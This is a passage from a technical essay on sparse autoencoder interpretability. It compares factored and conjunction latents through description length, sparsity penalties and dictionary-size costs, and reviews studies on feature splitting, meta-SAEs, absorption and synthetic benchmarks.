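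The difference comes from coding the latents separately. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, use a quantity called total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. They describe it as the extra cost of coding the parts of a message as if they were independent. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the parts really are independent. The message length is therefore

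bits per token = joint entropy + total correlation of the latents

Only the total correlation differs between the codes, so the shorter one is the one whose latents are closer to independent. For p = 0.1:

| ρ | Joint entropy | Factored code | Composite code |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (never together) | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.16 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.5 | 0.826 | 0.938 | 0.837 |
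| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 0.469 |

When the features are independent, the factored code uses no extra bits. The composite latents are then dependent, because when one fires the other two are off. As the correlation ρ rises, the factored code's latents increasingly repeat each other, and at ρ = 1 the code sends the same information twice. The factored code's advantage is largest almost exactly at ρ = 0, where it is only 0.016 bits per token, or about 1.6 bits per joint token.

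This criterion is much older than SAEs. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for ways to recode sensory messages so that their elements occur independently. They wanted an animal to be able to calculate how often any combination occurs from how often each element occurs, without having to learn the combination separately. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, describes the 1989 method as minimising the sum of the bit entropies among codes that lose no information. Ayonrinde and colleagues minimise the same sum over latents, but allow some error and restrict the decoder to adding directions.

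Barlow and colleagues also proved that enlarging the output channel can lower the entropy. The same happens in the A and B example, where a code with three latents is shorter than one with two when ρ is above 0.16.

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) argues that he had been right to stress the importance of redundancy in sensory messages but wrong to treat compression as its main use. He still values independent elements, because the frequency of a conjunction is then the product of the frequencies of its parts. But he points out that negative correlations between elements, although they add redundancy, reduce overlap and so make it easier to count how often a particular input occurs. The composite code has this property because its latents exclude one another, which adds 0.016 bits at ρ = 0 but lets us count the joint tokens with a single latent. Barlow was writing about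 brains, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that the shortest code is the most useful one.

### Adding the strengths

The two-feature model leaves out B, the bits for each active latent's value, because on/off features don't need any. If the features vary in strength, the comparison depends on whether their strengths are related.

If the magnitudes of A and B vary independently and the tolerance is tight, a token with both features needs two active latents in either code, so both codes send the same number of values. In the composite code, these are the conjunction latent and the latent for the stronger feature. At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, specifying which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per token in the factored code and 0.987 in the composite code. At ρ = 1, the composite code's figure rises to 1.042 because the latents for A and B must each still fire on 5% of tokens. If every value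 takes the same number of bits, the factored code is shorter at every correlation where the two features sometimes occur together.

The result reverses if A and B always have the same strength on joint tokens, because the composite code then sends one value where the factored code sends the same value twice. If A and B occur independently and each value takes B = 7 bits, the composite code uses 0.07 fewer bits per token for values but needs 0.016 more to identify which latents are active. The composite code is shorter whenever a value takes more than about 1.6 bits.

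When strengths vary independently, the composite and factored codes score equally under L0 and the composite code scores better under L1, so only description length favours the factored code.

### Three colours and three shapes in bits

Colour and shape are independent, so one might expect description length to favour separate latents for them. With uniform frequencies, each of the six attribute latents fires on a third of tokens, and each of the nine combination latents fires on a ninth:

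factored: 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits

composite: 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits

The composite code is shorter by almost a bit per token. The joint entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which the factored code exceeds by 2.34 bits and the composite code by 1.36.

Independence between colour and shape doesn't make the latents independent. If the red latent is on, the green and blue ones must be off, but the sender reports all three separately. A set of n equally common latents, exactly one of which is always on, wastes

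(n − 1) × log₂(n/(n − 1))

bits. This is 1 bit for two latents, 1.17 for three, and never more than 1.44, however many there are. The factored code has two such sets, so it wastes at least 2 bits, while the composite code has one set and wastes less than 1.44. For any two groups like these, with uniform values and no default, the composite code has fewer bits per token.

The result changes if the SAE's constant offset represents one combination, such as "red triangle". The factored dictionary then has four latents and the composite one has eight, so the factored code takes 4 × H(1/3), or 3.67 bits, and the composite code takes 4.03.

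| Values in each group | Factored, no default | Composite, no default | Factored, one combination as offset | Composite, one combination as offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.51 | 4.53 | 3.67 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 7.22 | 6.06 | 5.78 | 5.82 |
| 6 | 7.80 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 |
| 10 | 9.38 | 8.08 | 8.44 | 8.00 |

With this offset, description length favours separate colours and shapes if each group has five values or fewer. An L0 penalty also favours it, but an L1 penalty favours the centre of the nine vectors instead.

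With ten colours and ten shapes, the composite code is shorter with either offset, even though colour and shape are independent. Coding colour as one choice among ten and shape as another would take only 6.64 bits, the joint entropy. But that code would have to record which latents exclude one another, and an ordinary SAE doesn't group its latents that way.

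## How dictionary size enters the description length

With ten colours and ten shapes, the composite code takes fewer bits per token than the factored code, but its decoder has 100 directions instead of 20. The sender has to transmit every direction once. A larger dictionary also adds bits to every token in some codes, such as those that identify each active latent by its position in the dictionary.

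The GPT-2 example from Ayonrinde and colleagues has 65 active latents out of 25,000, which is enough to work out both bit counts. The break-even points are calculated from these numbers, not measured.

### The decoder cost

A decoder direction is a list of d numbers, where d is the length of the activation vector. At b bits per number it costs d × b bits. If a conjunction latent saves s bits each time it fires, it repays its own direction after

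d × b / s

occurrences. With d = 768 and b = 8, a direction costs 6,144 bits. Replacing two active latents with one saves 21.6 bits, so the conjunction latent repays its direction after about 284 occurrences.

In the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, 284 occurrences is only one token in 28 million. The whole decoder takes 154 million bits, as much as the activations of about 109,000 tokens. Spread over 8 billion tokens, it adds 0.02 bits per token to the SAE's 1,405. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the decoder term for this reason.

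Eight bits per number is only a convention. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, compressed images with learned dictionaries and rounded each dictionary number to a step of 1/√n, where n is the number of data samples. Each number then takes about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a term that depends on how predictable it is. For 8 billion samples, ½ log₂ n is 16.4 bits, which doubles the break-even count to about 585. *Structuring Sparsity* counts the bits for its dictionaries in nearly the same way. By its formula, a dictionary of 32,768 single directions adds 29 bits per token if it is used for 10 million tokens, and 0.4 if it is used for a billion.

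The decoder cost rules out memorising the data. With one latent for each of 8 billion vectors, each direction serves a single token, so including the decoder raises the description length from 40 to 6,184 bits per token. Memorising a vector gives a shorter description than the SAE only if the vector recurs at least five times.

### Combinations of several attributes

With k attributes of n values each, the factored code needs n × k latents and the composite code needs nᵏ. For five attributes with ten values each, the factored code needs 50 latents and the composite code needs 100,000, and the composite code's decoder takes 614 million bits to describe.

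The composite code still gives a shorter total description if the dataset is large enough. It activates one latent per token instead of five, so it takes 23.6 bits per token instead of 63.2, counting 7 bits for each active latent's value plus the bits for its position number. After 15.5 million tokens, this saving offsets the bits needed to describe the extra directions.

| Attributes with ten values each | Latents, factored | Latents, composite | Tokens needed to repay the decoder | Occurrences of each combination by then |
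|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 55,000 | 546 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 318,000 | 318 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | 15.5 million | 155 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 million | 8.4 billion | 84 |

These figures assume that all combinations are equally common and that all attributes on a token have the same strength, so the composite code sends one value per token while the factored code sends several. For on/off attributes, which need no value bits, the five-attribute figure rises to 53 million tokens.

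The bits needed to describe the decoder limit the number of combined latents only when there are so many combinations that each one appears on a few hundred tokens or fewer. Real combinations differ enormously in frequency, and this threshold applies to each one separately. A frequent combination gets its own latent, while the attribute latents, which add almost nothing to the message length, cover the rare ones. The dictionary with the shortest total message depends on how much text the researcher chooses to describe, because doubling the text justifies latents for combinations that were previously too rare.

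### The index cost

A position in a dictionary of D latents takes log₂ D bits. One more latent lengthens every position number by about 1/(D ln 2) bits, and each token uses L0 of them, so the extra latent costs

L0 / (D ln 2)

bits per token. In the GPT-2 example this is 0.00375 bits. A conjunction that saves 21.6 bits per occurrence must therefore occur on more than 0.017% of tokens, or about one in 5,800.

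This cost per token does not shrink as the dataset grows. Its total exceeds the decoder cost after about 1.6 million tokens, and a conjunction latent has to fire 1.4 million times over 8 billion tokens to be worth including in the dictionary.

Two independent features meet this condition if each is present on at least 1.3% of tokens. Most latents are rarer than that. The average latent in this SAE fires on 0.26% of tokens, so two independent latents this rare fire together on one token in 148,000. They would have to fire together about 26 times as often as chance predicts to justify a conjunction latent.

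Doubling the dictionary's width adds only one bit to each position number, or 65 bits per token when 65 latents are active. If the wider dictionary reaches the same error with 62 active latents, the message does not get longer.

The position code uses bits to record the order of the latents, which is unnecessary. Ramírez and Sapiro instead number the possible sets of active latents, which takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose L0 latents from D. *Structuring Sparsity* does the same with its blocks. Under this code, an extra latent in the dictionary still adds about 0.0038 bits per token, but dropping an active latent saves only 15.6 bits, so the break-even points rise to 394 occurrences and 0.024% of tokens.

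Identifying the active latents took many bits in practice too, more than encoding their values in the typical run that Ramírez and Sapiro plot. *Structuring Sparsity* also finds that identifying them takes up the largest part of the message, and attributes the advantage of blocks mainly to savings there, because one label covers all the latents in a block. For example, naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block holds three latents, naming the same 48 latents separately would take 497 bits.

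### Names that depend on frequency

An entropy code identifies each active latent with a number of bits that depends on how often it fires, instead of using the same number for every latent. Adding a rare latent leaves the other latents' codes unchanged, and a latent that never fires adds no bits.

The receiver needs to know how often each latent fires. Ramírez and Sapiro let the receiver estimate this from the samples already sent, starting each latent with a count of one half. This way, a latent that never fires adds about 17 bits in total over 8 billion tokens, which is negligible beside the 6,144 bits for its direction.

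For on/off features that are both rare, and that usually occur apart, a conjunction latent's saving per joint token under this code is approximately

log₂(r / 2.72)

bits, where r is the joint frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance. If r is below 2.72, the saving is negative and no amount of data repays the decoder direction. If r is 3, the conjunction latent repays its direction after about 43,000 joint tokens. If r is 10, it takes about 3,300, and if r is 100, about 1,200.

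The position code and the entropy code can therefore give opposite results for the same pair of features, so a claim that description length favours separate features has to specify the code. Independent features that are each present on 10% of tokens stay separate under the entropy code, but they occur together far more often than the position code's threshold requires, so that code favours a conjunction latent. If two features are each present on 0.1% of tokens and occur together ten times as often as chance, they share 0.001% of tokens. That is too few for the position code to favour a conjunction latent, but under the entropy code the latent saves 1.9 bits each time they occur together. The results differ because the saving under the entropy code depends on how strongly the features are associated, rather than on how common the pair is, as it does under the position code.

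### A bounce at the true number of factors

The total number of bits includes a penalty that grows with a dictionary's width, so it can be used to choose the dictionary's size. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, reports an early trial of this method on synthetic data.

The team wrote the activations as the product of two matrices, one holding the sparse activations of the latents and the other the dictionary. They fitted a 100-bin histogram to the entries of each matrix and added up the bits each entry would need under its histogram. The data were sparse vectors with a known number of factors, projected at random into 32 dimensions. The team tried to recover the factors at various dictionary widths and penalty strengths, using a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with an L1 penalty and no trained encoder.

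When the team plotted error against total bits, the solutions "bounced" at the width that matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that width gave the best trade-offs between error and bits, and their directions matched the true factors most closely. Anthropic wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

The choice of histogram probably helped. With a single histogram for all activations, an unused latent adds a zero on every token. Each zero takes about L0/(D ln 2) bits to encode, the same number that an extra latent adds to the indices in the position code. With a separate histogram for each latent, as Ayonrinde and colleagues use, unused latents would add no bits. Anthropic expected to revise its exact measure.

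Correlation between factors could also move the bounce. If some factors often occur together, a dictionary with latents for conjunctions of factors may need the fewest bits, and it would have more latents than there are factors. A bounce in real data might then mark the number of frequent combinations. The same notes list correlated features as a separate worry about dictionary learning, because they may be harder to separate.

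### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their selection rule to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, typically for more than 1,000 passes over the data, and set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each non-zero value to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error already varied between the SAEs.

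At the same error, the SAEs fell into three groups:

- Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions, because they sent many values. Their latents were small fragments of digits or dense patterns spread over the image.
- Wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying the active latents took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset.
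- The shortest description lay between them. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

In the MNIST experiment, lowering L0 at a fixed error led towards whole-digit latents, which combine several strokes. Minimising description length led to stroke latents instead, an intermediate level of combination, since each stroke is itself made of smaller fragments. The case for strokes as the right level is based on how a sample of latents looked, because MNIST has no list of true features.

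Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder here too, which matters for MNIST because the standard training set has only 60,000 images of 784 pixels. At 8 bits per number, each decoder direction adds 0.1 bits per image, so a thousand latents add 105 bits. About seven active latents take the same number of bits, at 5 bits per value and 10 per position. Including the decoder would shift the minimum description length towards narrower dictionaries and probably towards smaller strokes.

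Neither experiment used activations from a language model, so neither shows whether those activations have a bounce. If a model's features form a long tail of ever rarer ones, the total description length may change smoothly with width, with no size standing out. The experiments also didn't check whether the dictionary with the fewest bits kept correlated features apart. Repeating the MNIST procedure on a large model would take a lot of compute, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires many trained SAEs at the same error. They noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where latents stopped firing altogether. Looking for that width would take less compute, but they didn't test this method systematically.

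### Older experiments on images

Researchers compared factored and single-unit codes by their length long before SAEs. Hinton and Zemel (1994), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, split a message into the activities of the hidden units, the reconstruction error and a one-time "model cost" for the decoder. They assumed plentiful data and so ignored the model cost, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did 30 years later.

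The data were 200 small images of curves, each drawn through five points at random heights. One network had four pools of six units and chose one unit from each pool, which gives 1,296 possible codes. Another had all 24 units in a single pool and chose one.

| Network | Bits for the error | Bits for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pools of six units | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| One pool of 24 units | 36 | 4 | 40 |

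The factored network used more bits for the code but saved many more on the error. cybertronai's *Spline images & factorial VQ*, an unofficial rerun that departs from the original procedure, found the same ranking, with 22.0 bits against 65.3.

Both networks have 24 units, so the model description length ignored so far is the same for each. A fully composite network would need a unit for each of the 1,296 codes. With 96 pixels per image and 8 bits per weight, its decoder would take about 5,000 bits per image when spread over the 200 images, against 92 for either 24-unit network. With so little data, the decoder's length alone is enough to favour the factored code. Because the receiver knows that exactly one unit per pool is active, the sender also never has to report the other five, an advantage that ordinary SAEs lack.

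Ramírez and Sapiro used the total number of bits to choose the dictionary's size. One version of their method starts with no entries and adds them one at a time until the total stops falling. The other starts with a large dictionary and removes the least used entries. On natural photographs, a dictionary that began with 256 entries kept 250, and compressed test images from 8 bits per pixel to 4.1.

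On a single test image of boats, the answer depended on where the search started:

| Search | Entries in the final dictionary | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Removing entries from the general dictionary | 170 | 5.13 |
| Adding entries, with full training after each | 34 | 5.19 |
| Adding entries, with brief training after each | 20 | 5.22 |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, yet the total numbers of bits differ by less than 2%. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many entries there should be in this case, and a similarly small difference could leave an SAE's width undetermined.

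### Charging for width in recent work

*Structuring Sparsity*, the 2026 test of blocks on the image model DINOv3, adds up the bits for the activations, the dictionary and the reconstruction error, and compares 288 trained dictionaries with widths from 4,096 to 32,768. To decide how much error to allow, it degraded the activations step by step and measured performance on three visual tasks. Classification and segmentation got noticeably worse only after the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation did so after a loss of about 10%.

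The best block size fell as the dictionary widened, but the minima were shallow, and *Structuring Sparsity* treats only the direction of the effect as reliable.

Other recent work builds a charge for each dictionary entry into training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), which compresses the visual representations of models that process images and text, minimises

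‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + sum over latents k of ‖r_k‖∞

Here X is the data, D the dictionary and R the activations, and ‖r_k‖∞ is the largest activation that latent k has on any sample. The paper interprets this last term as the description length of adding a dictionary entry. It counts once per latent, however often the latent fires.

For A and B, a conjunction latent with a direction of length one adds 1.41 to the last term and lowers the L1 term by 0.59λ₁ on each joint sample. The L1 reduction outweighs the increase after 2.4/λ₁ joint samples, or about 24 if λ₁ is 0.1. Over a large dataset, the last term therefore discourages the latent as weakly as the decoder cost does. It would discourage the latent much more if training computed the maximum separately for each batch, because the increase would then apply to every batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens and λ₁ at 0.1, the pair would have to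 occur on about 0.6% of tokens for the latent to lower the total.

*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) tested a similar penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. At high sparsity, it reconstructed the images better than an L1 penalty and used fewer dictionary entries. The paper infers that the description is shorter because fewer entries are in use. This holds for the bits spent on the decoder, but the bits spent on activations also depend on how many entries fire on each image and how evenly the images share them.

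## What dictionaries trained on language models show

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so a researcher can't simply count how many latents match them. But the cost arguments make predictions that can be checked by training several SAEs on the same activations:

- Wider dictionaries should have more conjunction latents, because L0 and L1 don't penalise a spare latent.
- A tighter limit on L0 should also produce more of them, because each active latent saved is then worth more.
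- Frequent combinations should get latents before rare ones, because the saving is proportional to how often the features occur together.
- General latents should fire on fewer tokens once narrower latents cover their combinations.

Bricken and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the network itself has the finer features. It also predicts that wider dictionaries will have more specific latents, starting with the frequent ones, and will lose general latents. Only the prediction about L0, the number of active latents, clearly separates the two accounts. Changing the limit on active latents doesn't change the network, so if general latents appear and disappear as that limit changes, the objective is the cause.

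### Splitting in the early dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found that latents for things other than the word "the" also split as their dictionaries grew. In one dictionary, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64. Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco latent in a smaller dictionary. In a larger one, they found separate latents for landmarks such as Alcatraz and the Presidio near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

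Both accounts fit these examples. A latent for digits in base64 could combine separate "base64" and "digit" features, or the network could have a single direction for digits in base64. Templeton and colleagues also found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary didn't represent at all, so widening a dictionary adds new information as well as dividing existing information more finely.

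### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues separated these two effects with a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

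Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by decoder direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to lower its error.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. Between SAEs of the same width, only about 6% of latents fell below the similarity threshold for novelty. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3.

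If every old latent kept one counterpart, at most about 111 of the wider SAE's 768 extra latents were left for splitting or combining features. The first doubling therefore went mostly to new information. Conjunction latents face the most competition at this stage, because a narrow dictionary still leaves out many common features.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which plain splitting doesn't predict. The similarity threshold of 0.7 makes such cases hard to count. An even mixture of two orthogonal directions has a similarity of 0.707 with each, barely above the threshold. If the mixture is uneven, its similarity with the weaker direction falls below 0.7, and the latent looks like a finer version of the stronger one. An even mixture of three orthogonal directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel.

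Swapping groups of reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. This also points to merging, since replacing a punctuation latent with a comma latent still leaves one latent active. Leask and colleagues report in their main text that the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but in an appendix that they generally increased the error. Both can be true if a few swaps help a great deal. Swaps that only save on sparsity would lower L0 and increase the error, whereas swaps that capture finer features in the network should also lower the error.

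The whole series of dictionaries is just as ambiguous:

| Width | Average L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

All these SAEs had the same sparsity penalty. As the number of latents grows beyond 3,072, the error falls by another 40% while L0 barely changes. Novel latents raise L0 and swaps lower it, so the two effects may roughly cancel, but the totals don't show how much of the reduction from swaps is due to conjunctions.

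### Decomposing the decoder directions

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, and on average four were active for each direction. If a decoder direction of the first SAE is a sum of simpler directions, the meta-SAE should find them.

The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts and had to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with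 3,072 latents, and replacing them with their nearest matches there made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could be detail that a small dictionary can't capture, or something specific to Einstein. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so a latent that fires only for Einstein must encode more than those parts combined.

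A decomposable decoder direction does not by itself show which term of the objective produced it, or whether the objective produced it at all. At least four causes would leave the same kind of direction:

- The sparsity term favours a conjunction latent that replaces two or more active latents.
- Reconstruction error tilts a latent towards a correlated feature when the SAE has too few latents or too few active slots.
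- The network has its own Einstein feature, and its direction overlaps with the directions for scientists and Germany.
- The network combines features in a way that isn't simple addition. *PolySAE* (2026) uses "Starbucks" as an example, arguing that separate "star" and "coffee" latents can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both.

In the last two cases, a separate latent lowers the reconstruction error, so SAE training could favour it even if it doesn't reduce L0.

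A meta-SAE can also miss a combined latent. The latent for A without B has the same decoder direction as a plain latent for A, so the meta-SAE would find nothing to decompose. The two latents differ only in their activations. Dorrell's check of a GPT-2 SAE did use activations, but a code with either latent can pass it.

### Latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of latents fire on the same token, in work from a summer 2024 research programme. They used GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and public SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. Most latents were close to independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than expected by chance.

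Pairs of latents fired together steadily less often as dictionary width grew. Much of this decline follows from the number of active latents levelling off at about 30 per token, because spreading the same 30 over more latents leaves each pair with fewer shared tokens. The comparison with chance is more informative. Many pairs fired together much less often than independent latents would, and pairs that fired together more often than chance became rarer with width. Conjunction latents would produce both effects, because they fire in place of the latents for their parts. Plain splitting would too, since a latent for commas and one for full stops never fire together.

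Clarke and colleagues compared one cluster at two values of L0. In a Gemma SAE with an average of 80 active latents, separate latents fired for "some of" and "all of", and both fired for "most of". The balance between them shifted gradually from "many of" to "almost all of". In another SAE of the same width, with an average of 22 active latents, the latents in a similar cluster divided the phrases into more distinct categories, which Clarke and colleagues read as less compositional. This fits the argument that greater sparsity favours combined features, but it is a single cluster that they found by searching for interpretable cases.

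A dictionary can also learn a factored code. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven latents each fire for one day of the week, and an eighth fires alongside them when the token has no space in front. A composite code would use 14 latents, with only one active at a time. Perhaps tokens without a space are too rare for the gain in sparsity to matter. The eighth latent looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, and its role becomes clear only when it is examined with the latents that fire alongside it.

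Another test is to change one concept in a text and see which active latents change. Turning a red triangle into a red square replaces one of two active latents in a factored code, but the only active latent in a composite code. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes of meaning and found that sets of active latents combined as expected on synthetic inputs, but that on natural text the change in the set did not match the change in meaning. Composite latents would cause such a mismatch, but so would anything else that makes the set of active latents unstable.

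### Penalising latents that decompose

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the meta-SAE into part of the training. A meta-SAE learns alongside the main SAE, and the loss of the main SAE rises when the meta-SAE reconstructs its decoder directions easily. He trained BatchTopK SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, then compared one trained with the penalty to an ordinary one:

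| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between latents (\|φ\|) | 0.00227 | about 0.00210 |
| Score for automatically written descriptions (−1 to 1) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Rise in the network's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Here φ is the correlation ρ applied to latents instead of features. The average |φ| fell by 7.5%, the description score rose by 7.6%, and the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The gain in description score is an average over 20,456 matched pairs of latents, and the new latent scored higher in only 51.6% of them. Four additional ordinary SAEs had an average |φ| of about 0.00215, so the reduction relative to them is closer to 2%. Levinson says that the effect grows steadily with the penalty, but his strongest penalty raised |φ| in all three settings.

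On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the description score by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 latents. The co-occurrence results were mixed, and Levinson presents them as indicating only the direction of the effect because the SAEs had not finished training.

Lower correlation between latents is also poor evidence that an SAE has learned separate features. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, with a correlation of 0.5. The two latents of the factored code then have a φ of 0.5. The three latents of the composite code never fire together, so their average |φ| is about 0.05. An SAE could therefore lower its average correlation by learning more conjunction latents.

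Levinson's examples look like feature splitting and do not show conjunctions being taken apart. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fires on the word "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". With the penalty, each sense gets its own latent. The two senses never share a token, so using one latent for both did not reduce L0. The descriptions of the two new latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the old one.

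### Changing the limit on active latents

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide the clearest test of L0 in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which are language models adapted to turn a whole text into one vector. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

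They then looked at texts labelled by their first letters, and asked how often the best latent for "starts with a" fires on each two-letter beginning:

| Width | Active latents (k) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, other latents cover "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions include part of the "a" direction. This absorption fits the prediction that a general latent disappears once narrower ones cover its cases. At the largest width, the general latent reappears alongside separate latents for the two-letter beginnings.

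When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. The data, network and widths were the same, so neither the network's features nor width alone can explain why the general latent faded under the tighter limit. Mixing from too few slots can't fully explain it either, because a tilted latent would keep firing on the "ab" texts. The dip's disappearance agrees with the sparsity argument, which predicts no gain from conjunction latents when there are enough active slots.

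Peng and colleagues used correlated activations to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE, some of which form a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns". Dorrell's condition rules out latents that fire only alongside a broader one, but it is a result about L1, and TopK training does not penalise magnitude.

Peng and colleagues also report that 73% and 69% of the decoder directions in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. This doesn't conflict with Leask and colleagues, who asked how many of the larger SAE's latents were new. A match in direction, again at a threshold of 0.7, is little evidence about whether a latent is a conjunction, since the latent for A without B has the same decoder direction as A. Matching by activations is stricter and gave 60% and 66%, but it would still miss conjunctions of features that rarely occur together. If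 A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of tokens, the activations of the latent for A without B have a correlation of 0.94 with those of A. If the correlation between A and B is 0.5, this falls to 0.65, below the threshold.

Peng and colleagues explain the shared latents with a theorem that SAEs of growing size recover the most common features first, provided the number of active latents is right. The theorem compares only dictionaries in which any 2K directions are linearly independent, where K is the number of features active on each input. The directions a, b and a + b are linearly dependent, so when K is two or more the theorem excludes the composite code for A and B. The paper's support for separate features therefore depends on its experiments, which used embeddings of whole texts rather than activations for single tokens. Peng and colleagues name single-token activations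 as the natural next step.

No study here ranked pairs of features by how often they occur together and checked whether the more common pairs got latents first. The closest result is Peng and colleagues' finding that more common latents were more likely to persist, but it concerns latents in general, not pairs specifically.

### Data with known features

Synthetic data rules out the rival account, that the SAE found a real finer feature, because the researcher decides which features exist. *Broken Latents*, a post on toy models, used four orthogonal features, one of which occurred only when another did. An L1 SAE with four latents recovered the two independent features, but its latent for the general feature of the related pair fired only when the specific one was absent. The data contained no finer feature, so the objective produced this absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise traced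 mixed latents to a low L0 on correlated features, but their SAEs had no spare latents for conjunctions.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger synthetic data sets, with activations generated from known directions whose features fire with chosen correlations and varying strengths. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs on a version with 16,384 features, using five designs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. All had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so the experiment tests a shortage of latents. Testing the width prediction would also require training SAEs with more than 16,384 latents at several values of L0 and counting the latents that fire only when two known features occur together.

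## Objectives that change what a combination costs

L0 and L1 penalties don't increase when a conjunction latent repeats directions already in the dictionary. Several groups have changed the training objective so that repetition raises the loss, and others have restricted which latents can fire together. To keep A and B in separate latents, a change must raise the composite code's loss by more than that code saves in sparsity penalty. If each feature is active on 10% of tokens and the L0 penalty λ is 0.1, this saving is 0.001 per token when the features are independent and 0.0055 when their correlation is 0.5.

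### Penalising similar decoder directions

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposed adding a third term to the loss, the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. The term is zero for the factored code because a and b are at right angles. The conjunction latent points along a + b, at 45° to both, so it has a similarity of 0.71 with each and raises the term to 1.41. For colours and shapes, the term is zero with six attribute latents and 9 with nine combination latents, each of which shares an attribute with four others and has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them.

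If the new term has weight μ, the factored code for A and B has the lower loss when 1.41μ exceeds λp_AB. At a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 0.004 is enough. The term doesn't depend on how often a latent fires, so the most frequent pairs are the hardest to keep separate.

The penalty has to act on the decoder. One commenter pointed out that the conjunction latent's encoder weights are orthogonal to those of the other two latents, so a penalty on the encoder would miss the overlap.

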